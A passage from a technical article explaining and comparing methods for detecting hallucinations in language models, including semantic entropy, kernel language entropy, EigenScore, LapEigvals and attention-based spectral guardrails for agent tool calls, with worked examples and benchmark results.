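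Counting the clusters also works to some extent. When Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, on TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model answered incorrectly and 1.9 when it answered correctly. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA the gap was larger, with 0.66 for the count and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

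### The test in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which cover trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers, but they left the passages out because the models would have made too few mistakes with them. The models answered in one sentence, GPT-3.5 tested for entailment, and GPT-4 compared the main answer with the reference answer.

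They compared semantic entropy with three other scores. Naive entropy is the length-normalised sequence entropy described above. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when it is given its sampled answers along with the main answer and asked whether the main answer is true. The prompt includes up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts. Embedding regression is a probe on the model's final hidden state, trained on answers already marked as right or wrong.

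| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

The difference of 0.10 between semantic and naive entropy comes from grouping by meaning, since both use the same samples. Semantic entropy's averages stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It also needs no training, whereas embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than its test questions.

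Semantic entropy's advantage over P(True) is less certain. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) improved as models got larger. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) later tested both methods on Llama 2 70B Chat, using DeBERTa to test for entailment, and P(True) had the higher AUROC on four of five datasets. On BioASQ's life-science questions, P(True) scored 0.86 and semantic entropy 0.74.

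Farquhar and colleagues also measured how accurate a model becomes if it declines the questions with the highest scores. They averaged this accuracy over all possible cut-offs to get the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). Semantic entropy did best on this measure too.

The method targets only confabulations. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the similar-looking G12D. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods rewarded in training. All of these can produce the same wrong answer every time, which gives an entropy of 0.

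Because their test counts every wrong answer, including consistent errors, they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is plausible, but nobody labelled which errors were confabulations. They also suggest that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, because embedding regression can detect other kinds too and still did worse. This evidence is weaker, because each regression had thousands of inputs but only 400 training examples, and may have done badly for lack of data.

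### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph makes many claims, and resampling it produces paragraphs about different things. One version of a biography may describe the person's family and another their career, which would look like disagreement even if every statement were true. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by asking about each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
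2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The detector computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

If two of the three new answers to a question match the claim and the third does not, the claim and the answers form clusters of three and one, and the entropy is 0.56. If all four differ in meaning, the entropy is 1.39. When more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the detector assigns the maximum entropy.

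The researchers tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than an adapted version of P(True) and than a "self-check" (not SelfCheckGPT) that asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the detector rejected at least the most suspicious 20% of claims. With just 45 false claims, small differences like this one could be due to chance.

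The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography in the test. Farquhar and colleagues say most of its mistakes came from poorly aimed questions in step 2.

### Answers that overlap in meaning

The entailment test in step 3 treats two answers as either equivalent or different, but many pairs overlap in meaning without being equivalent. In a test by Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" when asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers went into separate clusters and the model appeared to be confabulating. One answer with the year and two with the date have an entropy of 0.64, although all three are compatible. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

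A looser test can merge such answers. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues put two answers together if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. But a looser test can make the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the samples for a person's birthplace are "France", "Paris" and "Lyon". If "France" comes first, both cities entail it and join its cluster, so the entropy is 0 even though the cities conflict. If "Paris" comes first, "France" joins it but "Lyon" starts a new cluster.

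Long answers cause a different problem, because two of them rarely entail each other in full. If each of ten answers lands in its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 regardless of the question. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) notes that the probability-weighted version then behaves much like naive entropy. The paper's alternative, SNNE, measures how similar each pair of answers is and consistently outperformed semantic entropy across nine datasets.

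### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin and colleagues also replace clusters with degrees of similarity. Their method, kernel language entropy, records the similarities between answers in a matrix called a kernel and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues:

1. For each pair of answers, run an NLI model in both directions. Score each direction 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and add the two scores to get a weight between 0 and 2.
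2. Treat the answers as a network with these weights as links, and compute its Laplacian L. This matrix has each answer's total weight on the diagonal and minus the link weights elsewhere.
3. Compute the heat kernel, e^(−tL). It can be pictured as heat spreading through the network for a time t, so that strongly linked answers end up with similar temperatures.
4. Rescale the kernel so that its diagonal adds up to 1. Its eigenvalues λ then also add up to 1.
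5. Compute −Σ λ ln λ, which is known as the von Neumann entropy.

For two answers and t = 1, the results are:

| Relation between the two answers | Weight | Kernel language entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entails the other | 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One entails the other, neutral in reverse | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Neutral both ways | 1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Each contradicts the other | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

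The second row is the BSkyB case. Semantic entropy scores it like an outright contradiction, while kernel language entropy scores it much closer to agreement.

Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of their method. For example, suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. A matrix with 0.1 on the diagonal and for every pair in the same cluster, and 0 elsewhere, has nonzero eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its von Neumann entropy is therefore 0.90, the same as the semantic entropy.

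Across 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets, kernel language entropy won more often than any of the baselines. With Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on SVAMP, a set of math problems. With Falcon 40B Instruct on Natural Questions, however, it scored 0.76, below semantic entropy's 0.78.

The method needs the same samples as semantic entropy but always compares every pair of answers. It also adds a setting, t. If t is too large, the entropy drops to almost 0 for any set of linked answers. Nikitin and colleagues found they could choose t without labelled data by plotting how quickly the entropy falls as they add links to an artificial network.

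### Too few samples

Ten answers may not include every meaning the model might produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared discrete semantic entropy from small numbers of answers with the probability-weighted version from 100 answers. On average, discrete entropy from ten answers underestimated the 100-answer value.

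Their correction is based on how ecologists estimate the number of species they have not yet seen. If many species appear only once in a sample, it has probably missed others. One standard estimate of how much the sample covers is 1 − f/n, where f is the number of meanings that appear once and n is the number of answers. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 answers, f is 1 and n is 10, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. An existing formula that uses this coverage raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06.

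This estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because the coverage is then 0. McCabe and colleagues' version switches to an estimate based on NLI probabilities in that case. This version came closest to the 100-sample value in all 20 combinations of model and dataset they tested. With Llama-3.1-8B on BioASQ, it cut the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

A more accurate estimate of entropy doesn't necessarily make a better detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An error that shrinks every score by the same proportion leaves AUROC unchanged. Error can change the order when it is larger for some questions than for others, and it tends to be larger when a question has many possible answers. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, the estimated number of meanings was itself one of the best black-box scores for finding wrong answers.

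### Questions with several good answers

Like SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy gives false alarms on prompts with several right answers, such as a request for a novel by Dickens. Ambiguous questions also cause false alarms. "When did the war end?" has a different answer for each war, so ten samples can produce a high entropy even when every answer is true.

One possible remedy is to estimate how ambiguous each question is and adjust the score accordingly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports mixed results. Semantic entropy's score for predicting errors rose from 0.676 to 0.765 in one setting, but only from 0.856 to 0.859 in another. In the first setting, adjusting with known ambiguity labels instead of estimates gave 0.663, slightly worse than no adjustment. The estimates may therefore have helped by capturing something other than ambiguity.

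### Low temperature and uniform answers

Lowering the temperature lowers semantic entropy, just as it lowers token entropy. Take a single token that decides between three meanings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The entropy is 0.90 at temperature 1 but only about 0.01 at temperature 0.1. Ten samples at temperature 0.1 would almost certainly agree, even though the model's first choice had a probability of only 0.6 at temperature 1.

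Very high temperatures are not ideal either, because they make the answers less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to how they sampled.

Training can have a similar effect to a low temperature. Developers usually train chat models to give answers that people prefer, and *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that this makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. In one experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, average token entropy fell by only about a third, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, but the variety between whole answers collapsed. If all the samples fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is 0 whether the answer is true or false. *Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates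 this with five samples that all make the same false claim.

### Semantic entropy probes

Drawing ten samples for every question takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single generation. The method is white-box, meaning it needs access to the model's internals, but once trained, the classifier adds almost no computation.

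For the training set, the model answers each question once, always picking the most probable token, and its hidden state at a chosen layer is saved. The model then answers each question ten more times at temperature 1, and the discrete semantic entropy is computed from these answers. A threshold splits the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups so that the scores within each group are as close together as possible. For example, scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3 would split between 0.5 and 1.6. A logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the hidden state. This training doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong.

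The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked nearly as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, so a system could use them to decline a question or look up sources before generating an answer.

Some of the highest figures are misleading because BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can do well there by recognising that kind of question. To check that the probes measured more than this, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, even though its training data contained no passages.

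Probes trained on semantic entropy and probes trained directly on whether answers are correct were about equally good at detecting wrong answers when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On datasets that were new to the probes, those trained on semantic entropy did better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it may look similar in the hidden states whatever the topic. A probe trained on correctness might instead learn which topics in the training set were difficult.

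Semantic entropy probes did not perform as well as the detectors that sample ten answers, including semantic entropy itself. They also share its main limitation, because the training procedure labels an error as "low" entropy when the model repeats it consistently. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later added the probes to an existing detector for models that retrieve documents before answering.

### Entropy from a single answer

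Token entropy needs the least computation, because it uses token probabilities and requires no extra samples, NLI model or trained probe. Its results vary widely between models. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, compared it with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that uses ten samples. On TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 with gemma-2-2b, close to SINdex's 0.80, but only 0.53 with Qwen3-14B, where SINdex scored 0.66.

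Token entropy does have an advantage when all the samples agree, because the model may still have been unsure at individual tokens. In one test in *The Alignment Tax*, 79% of questions produced only one cluster of answers. On these questions, token entropy was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.593, but the sampling methods did no better than guessing. Token entropy also takes almost no extra computation. The paper recommends starting with the detectors that use the least computation and running the others only when needed.

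A simple check on any entropy score is to compare its performance with that of answer length. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *The Alignment Tax* reports an AUROC of 0.849 for length and 0.724 for token entropy. Adding entropy to length raised the AUROC by only 0.002.

Averaging entropy over tokens can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If an answer about the heating value of coke has 15 tokens, and the model is unsure only about the number, the token entropies might be 1.5 for the number and 0 for the rest, which average 0.1. An alternative is the probability of the least likely token. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used this to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. It did as well from one answer, with a macro F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76, as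 semantic entropy did from five, with 0.75.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the average and the maximum in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. To compute their Calibrated Entropy Score, they collect token entropies from a set of reference answers, then calculate the share of those entropies at or below the new answer's average and the share at or below its maximum. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares. If the shares for the coke answer were 0.60 and 0.97, the score would be 0.76.

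They tested this method on 80 combinations of ten models and eight datasets. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of them, although the difference in overall ranking was not statistically significant. The improvement over older single-answer scores was small. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.008 below perplexity's to 0.021 above it, depending on the dataset. The method compares well with semantic entropy partly because semantic entropy did badly on some of the newer models, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65 on GPT-4o-mini.

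Villani and colleagues built the reference set from the same 500 answers they used for testing, which can make results look better than they would be on new data. The risk is smaller for the best-performing version, because it uses all the answers and no information about which are correct. They also warn that the score is less reliable for answers of fewer than ten tokens. No test based on token entropy can separate a model's false answers from its true ones if both have the same token entropies, which can happen when the model learned the falsehoods in training.

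## Spectral methods: eigenvalues of repeated answers and of attention maps

The eigenvalues of a matrix make up its spectrum, so detectors that use them go by the name "spectral". The name covers two different measurements. EigenScore and the answer-similarity Laplacian compare several answers to the same question, so they detect disagreement, as semantic entropy does. LapEigvals and spectral guardrails examine a single answer and measure how its tokens draw on one another through attention. Good results for one kind of measurement are no evidence for the other. (Some researchers also compute eigenvalues for networks of interacting agents, which describe the network rather than any answer.)

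### EigenScore step by step

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compute EigenScore as follows:

1. Sample K answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 0.5.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer.
3. From each hidden state, subtract the average of its own numbers. Then, for each pair of answers, multiply the two hidden states number by number and add up the products. This gives a K-by-K matrix C, with large entries where the model represents two answers similarly.
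4. Add a small constant α, set to 0.001, to each number on the diagonal.
5. Take the logarithm of the matrix's determinant and divide by K.

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues λ, so the score is also the average of their logarithms:

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI) = (1/K) (log λ₁ + … + log λ_K)

Step 4 is necessary because two identical answers produce an eigenvalue of 0, which has no logarithm.

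The calculation is short enough to do by hand for two answers. Suppose that each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself and s with the other, so the matrix has rows (1, s) and (s, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1 + s and 1 − s. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Similarity of the two answers | Eigenvalues after adding 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.001 and 0.001 | −3.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.991 and 0.011 | −1.91 |
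| 0.1 | 1.101 and 0.901 | −0.004 |

A higher score means more disagreement. One eigenvalue stays large even when the answers are identical, while the other shrinks towards 0 as the answers become more similar. Chen and colleagues call C a covariance matrix, but they subtract each hidden state's own average rather than the average answer, as an ordinary covariance matrix would require. Subtracting the average answer would make every eigenvalue 0 when the answers are identical.

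The justification for EigenScore is its link to entropy. If points follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, their entropy is half the log-determinant of their covariance matrix plus a constant, so points that are more spread out have higher entropy. EigenScore therefore resembles semantic entropy, but uses distances between hidden states instead of clusters. The resemblance is loose because ten answers are very few for estimating a distribution over thousands of dimensions, and the formula for Gaussian entropy assumes an ordinary covariance matrix.

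### Different wordings and different meanings

Chen and colleagues published the sampled answers, eigenvalues and scores for several questions they put to LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Four of these questions show what EigenScore responds to. Answers that score above −1.74 count as hallucinations.

| Question | Sampled answers | Different wordings | EigenScore | Flagged? | Main answer |
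|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the most Stanley Cups? | All Detroit Red Wings | 1 | −2.63 | No | False |
| What were the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor called? | All "electors" | 1 | −2.63 | No | True |
| Who said "Have you no sense of decency"? | 5 Joseph Welch, 4 Joseph McCarthy, 1 Stalin | 5 | −1.85 | No | True |
| When did they stop saying Mass in Latin? | 9 for 1969, 1 for 1965 | 6 | −1.59 | Yes | False |

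The first two rows have the same score, although one answer is right and the other wrong (the Montreal Canadiens have won the most Stanley Cups). SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy have the same weakness when a model repeats an error consistently. Reading hidden states doesn't remove it, because identical answers to the same prompt have identical hidden states.

The last two rows show that the score depends on wording as well as meaning. In all four examples, the number of eigenvalues above the 0.001 minimum equals the number of different wordings. The answers about Mass include "1969", "in 1969" and "around 1969", which count as three. These ten answers have a semantic entropy of 0.33 when grouped by year, while the answers about the quotation have 0.94 when grouped by person. EigenScore ranks the two questions the other way round. That order happens to match the labels here, but Chen and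 colleagues go too far in arguing that hidden states solve the problem of paraphrases.

The threshold also depends on the base of the logarithm, α and K. The published scores match base 10, so the threshold of −1.74 becomes about −4.01 for anyone using natural logarithms. With ten answers and base 10, each eigenvalue at the minimum contributes −0.3 to the score.

### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce consistent errors by changing how the model generates its answers. They noticed that some numbers in the second-to-last layer's hidden states were extremely large or small, and suspected these made the model overconfident. In one of their examples, LLaMA-7B kept answering that Freddie Mercury sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" (it was Clare Torry), and its hidden states had an average of 15 extreme values.

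Their remedy, feature clipping, limits each position in the hidden state to its usual range. A memory bank stores the hidden states of 3,000 recent tokens. The limits for each position exclude the highest and lowest 0.2% of its stored values. If the limits for one position are −8 and 9, a value of 25 becomes 9, and a value of 5 stays the same.

In four tests, clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012. It also raised the AUROC of simpler detectors by up to 0.018. These gains are small, and AUROC on all wrong answers doesn't measure how many consistent errors clipping turned into varied ones.

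### Results for EigenScore

Chen and colleagues compared EigenScore with perplexity, length-normalised entropy and lexical similarity, which measures how many words the answers share. For LLaMA-7B, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.728 | 0.834 |
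| Lexical similarity | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |

EigenScore's advantage is largest on CoQA and SQuAD, whose questions are about supplied passages. On TriviaQA, which has very short answers, perplexity does slightly better using a single generation.

The rule for marking answers as correct also affects these figures. In this table, an answer counts as correct if its similarity to the reference answer exceeds 0.9. Lowering that cut-off to 0.7 reduces EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA from 0.804 to 0.759.

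In a separate comparison on CoQA, EigenScore scored 0.712 with LLaMA-7B, and semantic entropy scored 0.649. This comparison is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues took the semantic entropy figure from another study. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, which scored 0.687, but they used its BERTScore version rather than the stronger NLI or prompting versions.

Performance improved as the number of answers rose to about 15, then levelled off. It fell sharply at temperatures above 1. The last token's hidden state worked better than an average over all tokens, and middle layers worked better than early or final ones. Computing the score took 0.06 seconds per question, so generating the answers takes nearly all the time.

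EigenScore has done much worse on other data. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) tested it on MUCH, a multilingual benchmark, and got AUROCs of 0.549, 0.398 and 0.579 with three small models. Text-based detectors that compare sampled answers, including kernel language entropy, also performed close to chance there, so the problem was not specific to methods that use hidden states.

### The answer-similarity Laplacian

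The eigenvalues of repeated answers are also available to people who can see only the text. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, treat each answer as a point in a network and link similar answers:

1. Sample m answers. They used 20 for most tests.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. The best of their three measures was an NLI model's probability that one answer entails the other.
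3. Average the two directions, so that each pair has a single weight w. These weights form a matrix W.
4. Add up each answer's weights, including its weight with itself, to get its degree. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
5. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), and its eigenvalues λ.
6. Add up 1 − λ over all the eigenvalues that are below 1.

The score is a soft count of meanings because, by a theorem about networks, the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of separate groups. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, with a similarity of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, three eigenvalues are 0, the other seven are 1, and the score is 3.

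When answers are partly similar, the score can fall between whole numbers. For two answers with similarity s, the score is 2 / (1 + s). A similarity of 0.99 gives 1.005, which is very close to one meaning, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 1.82, which is nearly two.

Unlike semantic entropy, this score does not depend on the sizes of fully separate groups. Ten answers score 3 whether they split into groups of 6, 3 and 1 or groups of 4, 3 and 3, although the semantic entropy is 0.90 for the first split and 1.09 for the second.

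Lin and colleagues also use the degrees to score each answer separately, which semantic entropy does not do. An answer's confidence score is its degree divided by m, which equals its average similarity to all m answers. With groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.6 for an answer in the largest group and 0.1 for the outlier.

AURAC is the average accuracy after a detector rejects the most doubtful answers. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, the soft count had an AURAC of 0.850, close to the best possible value of 0.870. Semantic entropy, which had the advantage of access to token probabilities, scored 0.792, and random rejection scored 0.612. With Llama 2, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the soft count, at 0.940 compared with 0.931.

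The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice between the eigenvalue and degree scores. One question asks why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, and the sampled answers included "There's no cure", "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". None of these clearly contradicts the others, so a similarity measure based on the absence of contradiction indicates low uncertainty, whereas one based on entailment indicates high uncertainty.

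Averaging the two directions in step 3 loses the direction of entailment. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the other way round, so the pair gets a weight of about 0.5 and a score of 1.33, the same as if the entailment were reversed. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) proposes a directed graph to keep that distinction.

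Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, like other detectors that compare sampled answers, need a temperature above 0 and may miss false claims that the model learned in training.

### LapEigvals step by step

LapEigvals does not compare answers at all. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucinations might involve bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. To test this, they treat each attention map as a directed network in which every token has links to itself and the tokens before it. The detector works as follows:

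1. Generate one answer and save the attention map from every head in every layer. Each map covers the prompt and the answer.
2. For each token, average the attention that it receives from itself and from all later tokens. This average is its normalised degree.
3. Put these degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D and subtract the attention map A, which gives the Laplacian L = D − A.
4. Read the eigenvalues off the diagonal of L.
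5. Sort each map's eigenvalues, keep the k largest and join the lists from all heads and layers.
6. Reduce the joined list to 512 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of inputs that vary most across the training examples.
7. Give these numbers to a logistic regression trained on labelled answers.

Step 4 is simple because a token cannot attend to later tokens. All entries above the diagonal are 0, so the matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each token's eigenvalue is the average attention it receives minus the attention it gives itself.

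Consider a map for three tokens with the rows (1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), leaving out the zeros:

| Token | Average attention received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.60 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Second | (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Third | 0.5 / 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

With k = 2, the detector would keep 0 and −0.05. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0, because no later token can attend to it. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive, because that token can attend only to itself.

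A token has a positive eigenvalue when later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself. If the second and third rows of the attention map were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the second token would receive an average of 0.45 from itself and the third token. Subtracting the 0.1 it gives itself leaves an eigenvalue of 0.35. The eigenvalues are then sorted, so the probe receives the largest values but no information about which tokens they came from.

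Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so keeping 100 eigenvalues per map still gives the probe 102,400 inputs. This is why step 6 is necessary.

### How well LapEigvals detects hallucinations

Binkowski and colleagues trained the probe on 80% of the answers to six sets of questions and tested it on the rest. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers and removed refusals. They compared LapEigvals with three other ways of using attention maps.

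AttentionScore comes from an earlier method and needs no labels. It adds up the log-determinants of the attention maps. Each map has zeros above the diagonal, so its log-determinant depends only on each token's attention to itself. For the three-token map it is ln(1 × 0.4 × 0.5), or −1.61. AttnLogDet gives the same log-determinants to a trained probe instead of adding them up. AttnEigvals gives the probe the eigenvalues of the attention map itself, which are also each token's attention to itself.

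These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1:

| Dataset | AttentionScore (no labels) | AttnLogDet | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEval | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

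LapEigvals did best on five of the six datasets, but most of its improvement over AttentionScore comes from training. On TriviaQA, training a probe on the log-determinants raises the AUROC from 0.532 to 0.842, and using Laplacian eigenvalues instead adds another 0.047. The attention maps contain useful information, but a fixed formula such as AttentionScore's extracts little of it.

The results were fairly stable when Binkowski and colleagues changed the set-up. Across four prompts on TriviaQA, the AUROC stayed between 0.882 and 0.895. Using all the layers was consistently better than using one, so the useful signals are evidently spread through the model. In a test at temperature 0.1, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.872 with all layers and 0.780 with the best single layer.

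In an initial test on TriviaQA, Binkowski and colleagues checked whether the ten largest eigenvalues differ between false and correct answers. They found a statistically significant difference in 91% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads, compared with 80% for the log-determinant. But they counted each eigenvalue as a separate example, which gave the eigenvalue test ten times as many data points and made significance easier to reach. The difference also doesn't establish that bottlenecks cause hallucinations, because it could reflect the type of question or the length of the answer.

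### Testing the probe on other questions

A company that trains a probe on one set of questions will usually want to use it on others. Binkowski and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and testing on another, again with Llama-3.1-8B. These are some of the AUROCs for LapEigvals:

| Test dataset | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on CoQA | Trained on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.702 | 0.830 | 0.590 |
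| HaluEval | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.552 |
| Natural Questions | 0.818 | 0.748 | 0.529 |
| SQuAD | 0.773 | 0.743 | 0.569 |
| TriviaQA | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.631 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.522 | 0.629 | 0.829 |

How much performance a probe loses on a new dataset depends on which two datasets are involved. A probe trained on TriviaQA scores 0.818 on Natural Questions, almost as high as a probe trained on Natural Questions itself (0.827). Both datasets contain short factual questions. On TruthfulQA, the probe trained on TriviaQA does little better than guessing.

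Probes may transfer poorly between TruthfulQA and other datasets because TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and these errors may look different inside the model from a failure to recall trivia. Binkowski and colleagues suggest instead that the cause is that TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and far more false answers than correct ones. The small training set might explain why a probe trained on TruthfulQA does badly on other datasets, but it can't explain why a probe trained on TriviaQA does badly on TruthfulQA. The small test set does make that last figure less precise.

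Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, warn that detectors based on internal signals, including attention, can miss errors that a model makes with high certainty. A developer who cares about such errors should include them in both the training and test data, since a high AUROC on trivia doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch them.

### Practical limits of LapEigvals

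The probe needs labelled answers from the model it will monitor. Another language model can label them, as GPT-4o-mini did here, but the probe may then learn the labelling model's mistakes.

Mitsuzawa and Garreau tried to avoid labels by measuring how much Laplacian eigenvalues change when the model answers the same question at ten different temperatures. One version of this method had an AUROC of 0.742 on Gemma-3-4B, 0.586 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.480 on Llama-3.2-3B. It also needed 50 extra generations per question, which removes LapEigvals' main advantage over sampling methods.

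LapEigvals is a white-box method, so only a closed model's developers can use it on that model. It also needs a separate probe for each architecture, because the number of inputs to the probe depends on the number of layers and heads.

An attention map has one eigenvalue per token, so keeping 100 of them also requires at least 100 tokens, counting the prompt. Binkowski and colleagues often got their best results with 100 eigenvalues per map, but on TriviaQA even five per map did better than AttnEigvals with 100.

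Text length can also distort the score, even when the pattern of attention is the same. If every token divides its attention evenly among itself and all earlier tokens, the second-largest eigenvalue is −0.083 for a text of three tokens and −0.00005 for one of 100. If false answers tend to be longer than correct ones, a probe can appear to detect hallucinations by picking up the difference in length.

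Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found in *Self-Attention as Transport* that answer length alone detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval, but only 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Comparing answers of similar length lowered the AUROC of some spectral measures by as much as 0.28. The 0.96 does not apply directly to LapEigvals' result on HaluEval, because Binkowski and colleagues had the models write their own answers. But it is a good reason to compare attention-based detectors, like entropy scores, with a baseline that uses only answer length.

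### Detecting bad tool calls without training

An AI agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as one that sends a payment or books an appointment. A call can have the right format but name a function that doesn't exist or contain an invented account number. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) proposes checking the model's attention before the call runs, without a trained probe.

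For each layer, the method averages every attention map with its transpose (the same map with rows and columns swapped) and then averages over the heads. The result is a symmetric network, in which each link between two tokens has the same weight in both directions. For the three-token map above, the links have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.15. The method then computes the network's ordinary Laplacian, which in this example has eigenvalues of 0, 0.37 and 0.73. These differ from LapEigvals' values of −0.40, −0.05 and 0 because the two methods define the Laplacian differently.

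Noël derives four measures from this Laplacian:

- The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue, 0.37 in the example. A low value means that the network is close to splitting into separate parts.
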